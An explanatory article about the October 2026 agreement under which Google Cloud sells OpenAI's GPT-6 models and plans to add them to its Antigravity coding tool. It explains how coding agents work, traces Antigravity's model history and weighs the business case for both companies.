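# OpenAI models in Google's Antigravity coding tool: the October 2026 agreement and what it means for coding assistants

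## Coding agents, Antigravity and Codex

Google's Antigravity and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, AI systems that read a codebase, edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat until they finish a task. Google built Antigravity around its own Gemini models, and OpenAI built Codex around its GPT models. The two products compete for the same developers, but in October 2026 the companies agreed that Google would sell OpenAI's most capable models to its cloud customers and bring them into Antigravity. This would combine one company's models with another company's coding tool, though most people have only used the model and the tool together as a single product.

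### One bug, from request to review

Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer pays with a voucher that covers the whole price. A developer opens the shop's code in a coding agent and types a request to find the cause and fix it. From there the work goes round in a loop:

1. The agent's software combines the developer's request with its own standing instructions and a list of available tools (search the code, read a file, edit a file, run a command). It sends all of this to a language model. This is a model call.
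2. The model cannot open a file. It can only produce text, and here the text is a structured request to search the code for the word "voucher". This is a tool call.
3. The software runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model's next reply requests the file that works out the order total, so the software reads that file and sends its contents too.
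4. One line in the file divides by the amount left to pay, which is zero for a full-value voucher. Before changing anything, the model writes a small test that places such an order and requests a command to run it. The test crashes, so the agent has reproduced the bug.
5. The model requests an edit that skips the division when the amount is zero, and the software changes the file.
6. The software runs all of the shop's tests. The new one passes, but an old one fails, because the receipt page needs the number that the code now skips.
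7. The failure message goes back to the model and another round starts: read the receipt code, edit it, run the tests again. This time they all pass.
8. The model replies with a summary and no tool call, which ends the loop. The developer reads the changed lines, then accepts them or writes back with what is wrong.

Google advertised Antigravity for much the same job. In its launch post, Google (2025) suggested having an agent reproduce an issue, generate a test case and implement a fix while the developer works on something else. Google Cloud also describes agents that investigate failures across large codebases by reading logs and tracing errors to their source.

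The loop doesn't guarantee a correct fix. The agent in the example stopped because the tests passed, but tests only cover what somebody thought to test. Human review at the end therefore matters, as do limits on what the agent may do along the way. In the business version of Antigravity, an administrator decides whether the agent must ask before each terminal command, may run commands freely inside a sandbox (an isolated environment), or may run them freely on the developer's own machine. According to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, the default is the last and most permissive option, but Google Cloud recommends one of the stricter two to customers who use other companies' models.

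### The model, the harness and the cloud service

Three separate things did the work in the voucher example, and product names tend to blur them.

The model chose each next step. A model is a trained network that takes in text and returns text, such as Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. In the loop above, the model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the software has to resend the conversation every round.

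Antigravity and Codex are harnesses, the software around a model that provides its instructions and tools and manages its memory and permissions. Many of the week-to-week changes in Antigravity are only to the harness. In October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google added a permissions picker and a command for compacting long conversations, and grouped the agent's file reads, edits and commands into one collapsible row. These updates did not change the models, though changes to a harness can affect how well a model performs.

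The cloud service runs the model, meters its use in tokens (words or parts of words) and sends the bill. The company that runs a model does not have to be the one that made it. On 23 October 2026, Gerstenhaber announced in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (2026) that Google Cloud customers could use the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, run by either Google or Anthropic.

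A model can be on sale at Google Cloud and still be missing from Antigravity. Google Cloud put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, according to Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*. But Google Cloud's list of models for Antigravity includes only two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Antigravity blurs the line between model and harness in one way, because it keeps using Gemini models when a developer selects Claude. According to Google Cloud, small Gemini models manage context and write summaries in the background, and a Gemini model generates images. According to a reply to *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a question on Google's developer forum, Gemini also indexes the codebase and operates the browser, and this background work is why users sometimes notice Gemini-like behaviour with Claude selected. An OpenAI model in Antigravity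 would presumably share the work with the same Gemini models.

### Antigravity from its launch to October 2026

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as its Gemini 3 Pro model, according to *What's New in Gemini 3.0* by Osmani (2025), a Google Cloud director who worked on the release. The first version had a conventional code editor with AI completions and a separate screen, called the manager, where a developer could start several agents and watch them work in parallel. Agents reported back through what Google calls artifacts (task lists, plans, screenshots, browser recordings), so reviewers did not have to scroll through every tool call. Individuals could use the preview for free on Mac, Windows and Linux. Fortune (2025) noted that users were running into usage limits that refreshed every five hours.

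Version 2.0 followed on 19 May 2026 and moved the focus from the editor to the manager. *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O* (Kurian, 2026) describes a standalone desktop app for directing many agents at once and a lighter command-line version. Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, also made Antigravity available to companies through Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for building and running AI agents.

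The new desktop app left out the code editor. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, said that Google had copied how the Codex and Claude desktop apps start and track agents, and that Google seemed undecided about what to do with the old editor. This is one newsletter's opinion, but it suggests that by mid-2026 the rival harnesses had become fairly similar, at least on the surface.

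Google then added Antigravity to products that people already paid for. In August it added the tool to Gemini Enterprise, its AI subscription for companies. Three editions were eligible, and administrators could turn the tool on for their staff and control spending (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds Antigravity to Gemini Enterprise subscriptions*). On 13 October Google built Antigravity into the Gemini app for Mac (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*), but only AI Ultra subscribers could code inside the app (Fraga, 2026, *Google integra o Antigravity ao app Gemini para macOS*). Ultra is the more expensive of Google's two main paid plans for coding in Antigravity, above AI Pro. It costs $99.99 or $199.99 a month in the US, depending on how much use the customer wants (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

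### Which models Antigravity has offered, and to whom

Antigravity has offered other companies' models since launch. The table shows the main changes up to the October agreement, but doesn't include every model offered.

| Date | Models | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss | Any individual, free, within usage limits |
| By 21 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI Pro subscribers, at least |
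| After version 2.0, May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss 120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | Individuals, including those on the free plan, within a quota |
| 13 to 15 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Individual subscribers, with AI Pro included from 15 October |
| About 20 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Google Cloud customers; apparently also paying AI Pro subscribers |

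The launch list Google published included both Claude and an OpenAI model, gpt-oss. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, meaning that OpenAI has published its parameters and anyone can run it. Google could therefore offer it without the kind of agreement it would need for OpenAI's frontier models, whose parameters OpenAI has not published.

The best evidence for the months after the launch is often users' posts on Google's forum. A reply in the thread *Anthropic released claude sonnet 4.6* announced that model's arrival, and an AI Pro subscriber's quota printout, in Brian's post in *New Linux antigravity*, shows it alongside Opus 4.6 on 21 February. A user's list in *Models changed just now while working* gives the spring menu. Such posts are decent evidence of what one account could see on one day, but weaker evidence of what Google offered everyone.

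Rival models did not always reach Antigravity promptly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, users in *Will Antigravity get Opus 4.8?* complained that Antigravity had already skipped version 4.7 and was still on 4.6. During the discussion, the Claude models disappeared from several accounts. Some posters thought the removal was deliberate. One reply blamed an intermittent issue and told them to log out and restart, while another user reported that the models were still there. Some of the angriest posters were paying for Ultra mainly to use Claude, and one of them cancelled.

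The October additions are better documented. Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its flagship, at the end of September. Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro*, reported that the model began to reach Antigravity on 13 October. Schoon (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*, reported its arrival for AI Pro subscribers two days later. In Gemini Enterprise, Argon is on by default unless an administrator has set a list of permitted models that omits it.

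Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came with more conditions. Reports of their arrival, such as GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026), appeared on 21 October, the same day as the OpenAI announcement, so the two are easy to confuse. Morange describes the Claude models as available to Google Cloud customers. In Gemini Enterprise they stay off until an administrator switches them on, accepts the provider's terms and allows pay-as-you-go billing. Developers can then choose from four "thinking" levels, each with its own menu entry, which set how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

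Google's announcements are less clear about whether individuals also got these Claude models. HelenTech's *Google AI Pro の無料試用、Antigravity で Gemini 4 Argon と Claude 5.5 が利用できず* reported that the free AI Pro trials bundled with devices such as Pixel phones exclude both Argon and Claude 5.5 in Antigravity, unlike the ordinary paid plan. If that is right, paying AI Pro subscribers do have them.

### Google's other coding tools

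Antigravity has replaced most of what Google previously offered individual programmers. Gemini CLI was a command-line coding agent, and Gemini Code Assist added Gemini to other companies' code editors. The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* reported that Google would close both to individuals, including paying ones, on 18 June 2026, while companies with Code Assist licences would keep their access. In place of these tools, Antigravity now has its own command-line program and extensions for editors such as Visual Studio Code, the JetBrains editors and Apple's Xcode.

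Android Studio, Google's environment for building Android apps, remains a separate program from Antigravity. Google Cloud includes both among the developer tools in a Gemini Enterprise subscription. A beginner might instead start in Google AI Studio, another separate product. On the day Antigravity 2.0 came out, AI Studio gained the ability to create Android apps from plain-language descriptions, according to SiliconANGLE's *With expanded Antigravity platform, Google accelerates agent-native software development* (2026).

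Two other Gemini-based agents overlap with Antigravity without replacing it. CodeMender looks for security flaws in code, then proposes and tests repairs. Gemini Spark is a general office assistant that can hand off programming work. In one of Kurian's examples, Spark detects a product request that needs a fix, works with Antigravity to suggest code changes, and opens a ticket so the development team can review them.

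### Codex

Codex would handle the voucher bug through the same cycle of model calls, tool calls, edits and tests, followed by review. OpenAI offers it as a command-line program and a desktop app, among other forms. Codex is the harness, and OpenAI both makes the model and runs the service behind it. Google is in the same position when a developer uses Gemini in Antigravity, but Antigravity has also offered other companies' models from the start.

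OpenAI's subscriptions cover both Codex and its chatbot, ChatGPT, and new models can reach both at once, as GPT-6 Astra did in early September 2026. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that the model went first to Business customers and to Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, with the $20 Plus plan to follow. For heavy individual users, the top plans from OpenAI and Google therefore cost about the same.

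The name "Codex" can be confusing because OpenAI uses it for models as well as its coding agent. In a post on Google's forum titled *Antigravity is falling behind without GPT 5.3 Codex support*, a user asked for one of these models, GPT-5.3 Codex, and complained that Antigravity had "zero support for GPT Models". The user overlooked gpt-oss, which was on Antigravity's model menu at launch and again in the spring, but gpt-oss was not the frontier OpenAI model they wanted.

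## What Google and OpenAI announced, and what has been delivered

On 21 October 2026, Google Cloud gave selected business customers test access to three OpenAI models. OpenAI planned to put the models on general sale "in the coming weeks" and bring them to Antigravity "soon". Neither step had been publicly confirmed by early December, although the most recent evidence, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, only runs to 23 November.

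### The three models and the limited preview

The three models are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google recommends Astra for demanding coding, research and professional work. It describes Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra but cheaper, and Luna as a fast, low-cost model for everyday tasks. The version numbers differ because OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026). That left the older GPT-6 Astra as the top model on offer.

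Google called the test a private preview, a limited release that customers need an invitation to join. The product has not reached general availability, when any eligible customer can buy it and use it in production. OpenAI linked to a form for requesting access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026), approved customers could use the models for development and internal testing, but not in production.

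The production rule is fairly clear for an app that calls a model whenever a customer asks a question. The company can build the app and let its own staff try it, but it can't open the app to customers. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes an executive at Box, which stores business documents, on Box's plan to offer OpenAI's models to its customers through Google Cloud. Under the preview's terms, Box could test that service but not launch it.

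The rule is harder to apply to a coding agent, because the company may later put the agent's code into a live product. It isn't obvious whether the online shop with the voucher bug could release a fix that GPT-6 Astra wrote during the preview, so a careful company would ask Google first.

### What was due, and when

The announcements set out three stages:

- On 21 October, invited customers could call the three models through Google Cloud's APIs (the interfaces that let other software use a model). They could also connect OpenAI's Codex to the models there.
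- "In the coming weeks", OpenAI expected the models to reach general availability on Google Cloud.
- "Soon", OpenAI models would be available in Antigravity. OpenAI also named the Gemini Agent, and Google named Gemini for business. Neither company gave a date for any of these.

News reports sometimes failed to separate the timing for Antigravity from the timing for general availability on Google Cloud. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, mentioned Antigravity and in the next line gave "the coming weeks" for general availability, which a reader could easily take to cover Antigravity too. *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), which follows OpenAI's announcement almost word for word, says only "soon" for Antigravity and gives the timetable for general availability in a separate paragraph. OpenAI could therefore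 make its models generally available on Google Cloud on schedule while Antigravity users were still waiting.

### Buying OpenAI's models from Google

Customers buy access through Google Cloud Marketplace, where Google sells other companies' products to its cloud customers. The charges go on their ordinary Google Cloud invoice, so they don't need to set up separate billing with OpenAI.

They also count towards committed spend, the money a company has contracted to spend with a cloud provider over a set period. If a company has promised Google Cloud $10 million over three years and has $2 million left to spend in the final months, it could use some of that $2 million on OpenAI's models instead of asking for a new budget. The agreement could make the models easier for such a company to buy, even if they cost no less per token than they do directly from OpenAI.

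The models also qualify for Google's Flexible Savings Plans. Pogorelec explains that customers on these plans commit to a monthly spend and pay less per token across several companies' models. Cloud providers also often give free credits to start-ups and charities, but Digital Matters found no statement from either company on whether customers could spend promotional or nonprofit credits on OpenAI's models.

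### Codex through Google Cloud, or OpenAI's models in Antigravity

The agreement covers two ways of coding with an OpenAI model. The first keeps OpenAI's harness but changes where the model runs, and the second replaces OpenAI's harness with Google's.

Suppose the online shop is a Google Cloud customer with a place in the preview. A developer there can keep using Codex, as the command-line program or the desktop app. Codex still runs the whole loop, but it sends its model calls to Google Cloud instead of OpenAI's own service. GPT-6 Astra runs there and returns the next step to Codex. Google Cloud counts the tokens and bills the shop.

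OpenAI described this as bringing Codex "agentic workflows" into Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of more than 200 models. According to Pogorelec, developers connect the copy of Codex on their own machine, and Google Cloud processes the model requests. Google would therefore not host Codex itself, though OpenAI's wording could give that impression.

Amazon's cloud customers already had much the same option, after OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft ended earlier in the year. On 8 September, AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that customers could set up Codex to use Astra through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Google first offered Astra six weeks later, in preview.

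To use an OpenAI model in Antigravity, the developer would choose GPT-6 Astra from the menu below the prompt box and type the same request about the voucher. Antigravity would then run the loop instead of Codex, with Astra doing the main reasoning and Gemini models presumably still handling the background jobs.

She probably couldn't switch models halfway through a fix, either. According to an early version of the *Models* page in Google Antigravity's documentation, a change of model takes effect only after the agent finishes its current turn or the user cancels it. If she started the voucher fix with Gemini and then selected Astra, Gemini would finish that round of searches, edits and tests first.

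Google has not said where Antigravity would send calls to an OpenAI model. The same early page describes Antigravity's main models as coming from Model Garden, so the calls would probably go to Google Cloud. Google would probably also handle billing, perhaps with pay-as-you-go charges like those for Claude 5.5, but it has not announced an arrangement.

| | Codex as OpenAI sells it | Codex through Google Cloud | OpenAI model in Antigravity |
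|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | OpenAI's Codex | OpenAI's Codex | Google's Antigravity |
| Where the model runs | OpenAI's service | Google Cloud | Probably Google Cloud |
| Who bills | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Probably Google |
| Status on 21 October 2026 | On sale | Limited preview | Promised "soon" |

Favorable early reports about using Astra in Codex through Google Cloud are evidence about Google's servers and billing, but they provide very little evidence of how Astra would perform in Antigravity.

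### What had arrived by early December

Google Cloud's release notes for Agent Platform are the best public record of which models it sells. The notes from 7 October to 23 November list no GPT-6 or GPT-6.1 model, either in preview or on general sale. They also don't list GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of OpenAI's top model.

Google Cloud recorded several other model releases in those weeks. It listed xAI's Grok 4.7 as generally available on 27 October. On 9 November it added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also generally available, and three of Meta's Muse models in preview. Three new Gemini 4 models became generally available in November too. If OpenAI's models had been generally released, Google would probably have recorded that as well.

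But the notes aren't a complete record. Their only entry for 21 October is an update to CodeMender, Google's security tool, with no mention of the OpenAI preview starting. They also have no entry for the Claude service that Anthropic runs itself, which went on general sale through Google Cloud Marketplace the same week. OpenAI's models are also sold through Marketplace, so a general release of them could be missing too. Still, both companies announced the invitation-only test, so they would probably announce general sales too.

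Searching the notes for "OpenAI" also returns entries that did not put an OpenAI model on sale. On 26 October, Google extended one of its tools for enforcing rules on AI agents so that it could check agents that use OpenAI's API. The Muse models accept requests in an OpenAI-compatible format.

The evidence on Antigravity is thinner but points the same way. In Google Cloud's recap of its October announcements, Morange listed the OpenAI models as available on Google Cloud and, in a separate item, the two Claude 5.5 models as available in Antigravity, but didn't mention OpenAI models in Antigravity. Releasebot, which republishes Antigravity's changelog, also didn't mention OpenAI in its summary of version 2.31.0, released on 9 November.

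A changelog can omit a new model, because Google can change the model menu without releasing a new version of the app. Some users have seen the menu change while they were working. A screenshot of the menu could confirm that Google has added a model under the October agreement, but it would have to show one of the GPT-6 models. An OpenAI name alone would not be enough, because it could be gpt-oss.

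This doesn't mean the companies have broken a promise. By 23 November fewer than five weeks had passed, which fits most people's idea of "the coming weeks", and "soon" has no deadline. But a company choosing a coding tool in early December should not count on having OpenAI's frontier models in Antigravity by a particular date.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has published the financial terms. The public doesn't know how they divide the revenue when a Google Cloud customer uses GPT-6 Astra, whether Google guaranteed OpenAI a minimum amount, or how long the agreement lasts. Without these terms, outsiders can't work out how much either company earns when a customer chooses an OpenAI model over Gemini.

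As of 22 October, according to Digital Matters, the companies had also not disclosed prices, the regions where the models would run, or who operates the system that serves them. Google said the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but that doesn't establish who operates the system, because Google Cloud already sells one version of Claude that Google runs and another that Anthropic runs. A company with strict rules about who can handle its data would want to know which arrangement applies to OpenAI's models.

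The biggest open question for individual developers is whether they will get OpenAI's models in Antigravity at all. OpenAI said the plan would give "enterprise customers" more choice, and the preview is open only to businesses, which suggests companies will come first. However, AI Pro subscribers apparently got the Claude 5.5 models too, so Google may do the same with OpenAI's. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether it will, or how much use a monthly plan would include.

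The companies have also not said which OpenAI models Antigravity will offer. It could get all three from the preview, only the cheaper ones, or a newer version such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Nor have they said whether developers could use an existing Codex subscription in Antigravity. The only payment method they have described is through Google Cloud, so a Codex subscription may not cover the use of OpenAI models there.

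## The case that Google gains by selling its rivals' models

Google competes with OpenAI for business customers, but people who think it gains by selling OpenAI's models alongside Gemini point out that Gemini is only one of its products. A customer who prefers GPT-6 Astra can still pay Google for storage, databases, security and a coding tool, which it might otherwise buy from Amazon or Microsoft.

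### Kurian's open platform

Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, made this argument well before the OpenAI agreement. In CRN's *Google Cloud CEO*, he said that enterprises "want to choose a platform that gives them choice". In the October announcement, he again talked about choosing the right model for each job, for both quality and cost. Pogorelec gives the example of a customer-service assistant that could sort incoming messages with a cheap model and send the complicated complaints to a more capable one.

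In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* (April 2026), the interviewer asked whether Google would still win if Anthropic took deals from Gemini. Kurian replied that Google doesn't see this as "a zero sum", because it earns money from many parts of its technology. Most large AI labs use some of it, including TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud CEO Kurian on AI model evolution* (2026) reports that Kurian also told analysts Google wants as many kinds of revenue as possible to pay for its models and data centers.

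Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that the OpenAI deal shows Google's confidence, because Gemini now has to win customers with OpenAI "sitting right next to it". Leone doesn't think the deal necessarily hurts Gemini, since customers pay Google for its platform, data services and security whichever model they use. Leone may be right, but a company worried about losing customers could have signed the same deal, so the deal is weak evidence of confidence.

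Google also advertises the range of models it sells. Morange describes Google Cloud as the only very large cloud provider with all three leading closed models, those from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Amazon and Microsoft also sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the one they lack must be Gemini. Google's claim to be unusually open therefore depends partly on its rivals not having Gemini. In October, only invited customers could use the OpenAI models.

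### The argument in four steps

The business case has four premises:

1. Many companies want OpenAI's models but don't want to move their data out of Google Cloud.
2. If Google didn't sell those models, some of these companies would take the work to another cloud.
3. Google earns money when customers use OpenAI's models on its cloud.
4. Keeping a developer in Antigravity is worth more to Google than the Gemini calls it loses to OpenAI.

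### Do companies want to buy models from their cloud provider?

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that customers buy AI models through cloud providers. *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (Hu, 2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. According to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026), cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts total revenue for that half-year at $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the clouds.

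Anthropic didn't keep all of that. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through a cloud as revenue, including the cloud provider's share. The percentages also don't separate Google's sales from Amazon's. Still, many companies will clearly buy a leading model from a cloud provider when they can.

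One likely reason is their data. Leone said many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without moving their data, and Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has described similar demand there. The online shop from the voucher example might keep its orders in a Google database and want a model to answer customers' questions about them. If the model is on Google Cloud, the shop can use its existing access controls.

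The demand for models close to company data is a better reason to sell OpenAI's models in Model Garden than to put them in Antigravity. To fix the voucher bug, the agent needs the shop's code and tests, which may be on the developer's laptop, and it may not need the order database.

### Would customers otherwise leave?

Google wasn't obviously losing customers before the agreement. Its cloud business grew faster in each quarter of 2026:

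| Quarter of 2026 | Google Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First | Over $20 billion | 63% |
| Second | $24.8 billion | 82% |
| Third | $30.7 billion | 103% |

The third quarter ended three weeks before the OpenAI preview began, so none of this growth came from the preview. In the second quarter, Amazon's cloud business grew 37% and Microsoft's 42%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. Microsoft had OpenAI's models throughout that quarter and still grew about half as fast as Google. Google might have grown even faster with them, but it clearly didn't need them to grow quickly.

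Google's explanation for the growth fits Kurian's broader argument better. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that, on the third-quarter earnings call, Kurian credited both AI and ordinary cloud services and called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor". Some of the growth therefore came from selling hardware. Google first counted TPU sales to outside customers as cloud revenue in the second quarter, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

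There is no good public estimate of how many customers would leave a cloud provider because it lacked OpenAI's models. Amazon's experience could help produce one, but Fried notes that neither Amazon nor OpenAI has said how much extra business their arrangement brought in.

Google may also have had more demand than it could serve. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google remained "supply constrained". If that is still true, chips that run Astra can't run something else, and Google gains only if Astra is a better use for them. Google is adding capacity quickly, but at a high cost. In the third quarter, its parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditures and had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The cloud business was still profitable, with a margin of 36.2%.

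### What Google earns when a customer picks OpenAI

Cloud providers usually take a cut of sales through their platforms, as Hu notes, but the size of Google's cut here isn't public. Google may also earn money from running the models, depending on who pays for the computing.

Whether the sales are worthwhile depends heavily on what customers would have bought instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar spent on Astra and 40 cents on each dollar spent on Gemini. Each dollar spent on Astra then leaves Google 10 cents better off if the customer would otherwise have gone to Amazon, but 30 cents worse off if the customer would otherwise have used Gemini. Google would be worse off overall if more than a quarter of Astra spending came from people who would have used Gemini, unless it made up the difference by selling them other things.

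A company with $2 million left on a committed-spend contract already owes Google that money. If it spends the money on OpenAI's models, Google presumably has to pass most of it on to OpenAI. Google would benefit later, if the company signs a bigger contract because it found this one useful.

However, many customers may not have an unspent balance. Pichai said in July that existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%, and for those customers OpenAI purchases could be new revenue for Google. He also said that transactions on Google Cloud Marketplace had grown more than sevenfold in a year, so Google was already doing well as a reseller, though he didn't say how much it earned from those transactions.

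### Is it worth keeping a developer in Antigravity?

Kurian told investors that one AI sale leads to others. Customers who build agents also buy computing power to run them, storage for their memories and databases for the information they need. A shop whose developers work in Antigravity may be more likely to run its next app on Google Cloud, which could be worth far more to Google than the tokens used to fix the voucher bug.

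Pichai said Antigravity had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July, so offering a rival's models hadn't stopped it from attracting users. The Ultra subscriber who canceled over missing Claude models is only one user, but Google would want to keep heavy, paying customers like that.

Individual subscribers pay the same monthly price whichever model they use, but Google probably has to pay the other company when they use its model. A subscriber who used Astra all day could cost Google more than she paid, which would be a good reason to set tight usage limits. Business customers who pay by the token don't create this problem.

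Keeping a developer on Antigravity is plausibly worth more to Google than the Gemini calls it loses when that developer uses a rival's model, especially if the developer's company already uses Google Cloud. Nobody outside Google can currently check this, because Google hasn't published Antigravity's revenue or how many of its users go on to buy other cloud services.

### The risk to Gemini

The main objection is that Google would give up an advantage in its own tool. Developers who use Antigravity try Gemini by default. If they can switch to Astra whenever Gemini performs poorly, Google could lose Gemini usage and the feedback that would help it fix the model's weaknesses.

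In the Stratechery interview, Kurian said that Google adds the workflows it sees with customers to Gemini's "reinforcement loop". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. The voucher bug could become such a task, with the shop's tests providing the score. If developers give their hardest bugs to Astra, Google might not find out which ones Gemini gets wrong.

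Google can't easily make up for this by studying Astra's answers. According to Pogorelec, Google has promised that it won't use customers' prompts, context or outputs from the OpenAI service to train foundation models. It might still learn something by tracking which models developers choose for different kinds of work, but neither company has said whether the agreement allows that.

There are some good replies to the objection:

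- A developer who would otherwise use Codex isn't giving Gemini any feedback now. If she moves to Antigravity to use Astra, Gemini models would probably still do some of the background work, and she might try Gemini for other tasks.
- Google has many other sources of feedback. Customers were sending its models about 22 billion tokens a minute through its APIs in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google's own programmers also use Antigravity.
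- Seeing developers choose a rival's model would put pressure on the Gemini team to improve.

How much Google has to lose depends on how much coding work Gemini does now. There seem to be no public figures for this, or for how often Antigravity users choose each model. The closest evidence is from Ramp, a corporate card company. 凤凰网 reports that, in Ramp's data, most business spending on AI goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. The data covers much more than coding, and card data could miss Gemini use that companies pay for through a Google Cloud invoice.

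Other evidence suggests that Gemini is behind in coding. The Stratechery interviewer told Kurian in April that people were mostly talking about Claude and Codex, and Kurian answered with customer examples and total token use, not coding figures. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by February, according to Futurum Group. If Gemini's share of coding is small, Google has fewer Gemini users to lose by offering Astra. But Antigravity would then be one of the few places where Google can learn much from people coding with Gemini, so losing those users could hurt more.

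The risk seems larger for Antigravity than for Model Garden. Companies shopping in Model Garden have usually already decided to compare models, while many Antigravity users may stick with the default. Google can reduce this risk by keeping Gemini as the default, but that would make Antigravity less neutral.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google's stake in Anthropic gives it another reason not to be neutral. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Google would hold 13.7% of Anthropic after its planned stock market listing. The shares would generally carry no votes, but Google would still benefit if Anthropic became more valuable. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue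 targets.

Anthropic is also a major Google customer. It has committed to spend at least $269 billion on computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it buys TPU systems from Google. When a developer picks Claude in Antigravity, Google can benefit as a reseller, a supplier and a part-owner. OpenAI also rents computing from Google, but Google has no known stake in it. All else being equal, Google would probably prefer that a customer choose Gemini, then Claude, then an OpenAI model.

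There is little sign so far that Google's stake in Anthropic has led it to favor Claude. Antigravity was slow to add some new Claude models. Its default settings for companies favor Gemini, but they don't show whether Google would favor Claude over OpenAI's models. That will be easier to judge once OpenAI's models reach Antigravity and customers can compare how quickly Google adds each company's new models, what limits it sets on them and how much it charges.

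## The case that OpenAI gains by appearing in a rival to Codex

OpenAI's case for the agreement is mostly about Google Cloud's customers, and Antigravity is a small part of it. A longtime Google Cloud customer already has its data there, its security team's approval for the service, and a budget for it. If OpenAI's models aren't sold there, a team that wants one has to get a new supplier approved first, and some teams will just use Gemini or Claude instead.

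Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, made the same point in *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden*, calling the agreement an important step in offering OpenAI's best models and Codex "where customers are already building". He didn't mention that Antigravity competes with Codex, which is normal for a launch statement. OpenAI has used the argument for other clouds too. In June, it told Oracle's cloud customers that they could spend their existing credits on its models and Codex "without creating a new purchasing path" (OpenAI, 2026).

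### Why a model missing from a cloud loses sales

OpenAI emphasizes regulated industries, where a company has to control who can see sensitive data. A bank that bought from OpenAI directly, instead of through Google Cloud, would have to check OpenAI's controls as well as Google's, and perhaps send customer records to OpenAI.

There is some evidence that this costs OpenAI business. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among companies. She wrote the memo six months before the Google announcement, so it wasn't an attempt to promote the deal. 최 (2026) argues in *오픈AI, 구글클라우드에도 공급⋯AI 모델 '멀티클라우드' 경쟁* that cloud marketplaces, spending commitments and data controls already directly affect which models companies choose. Anthropic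 makes nearly half its sales through clouds, which is consistent with that argument.

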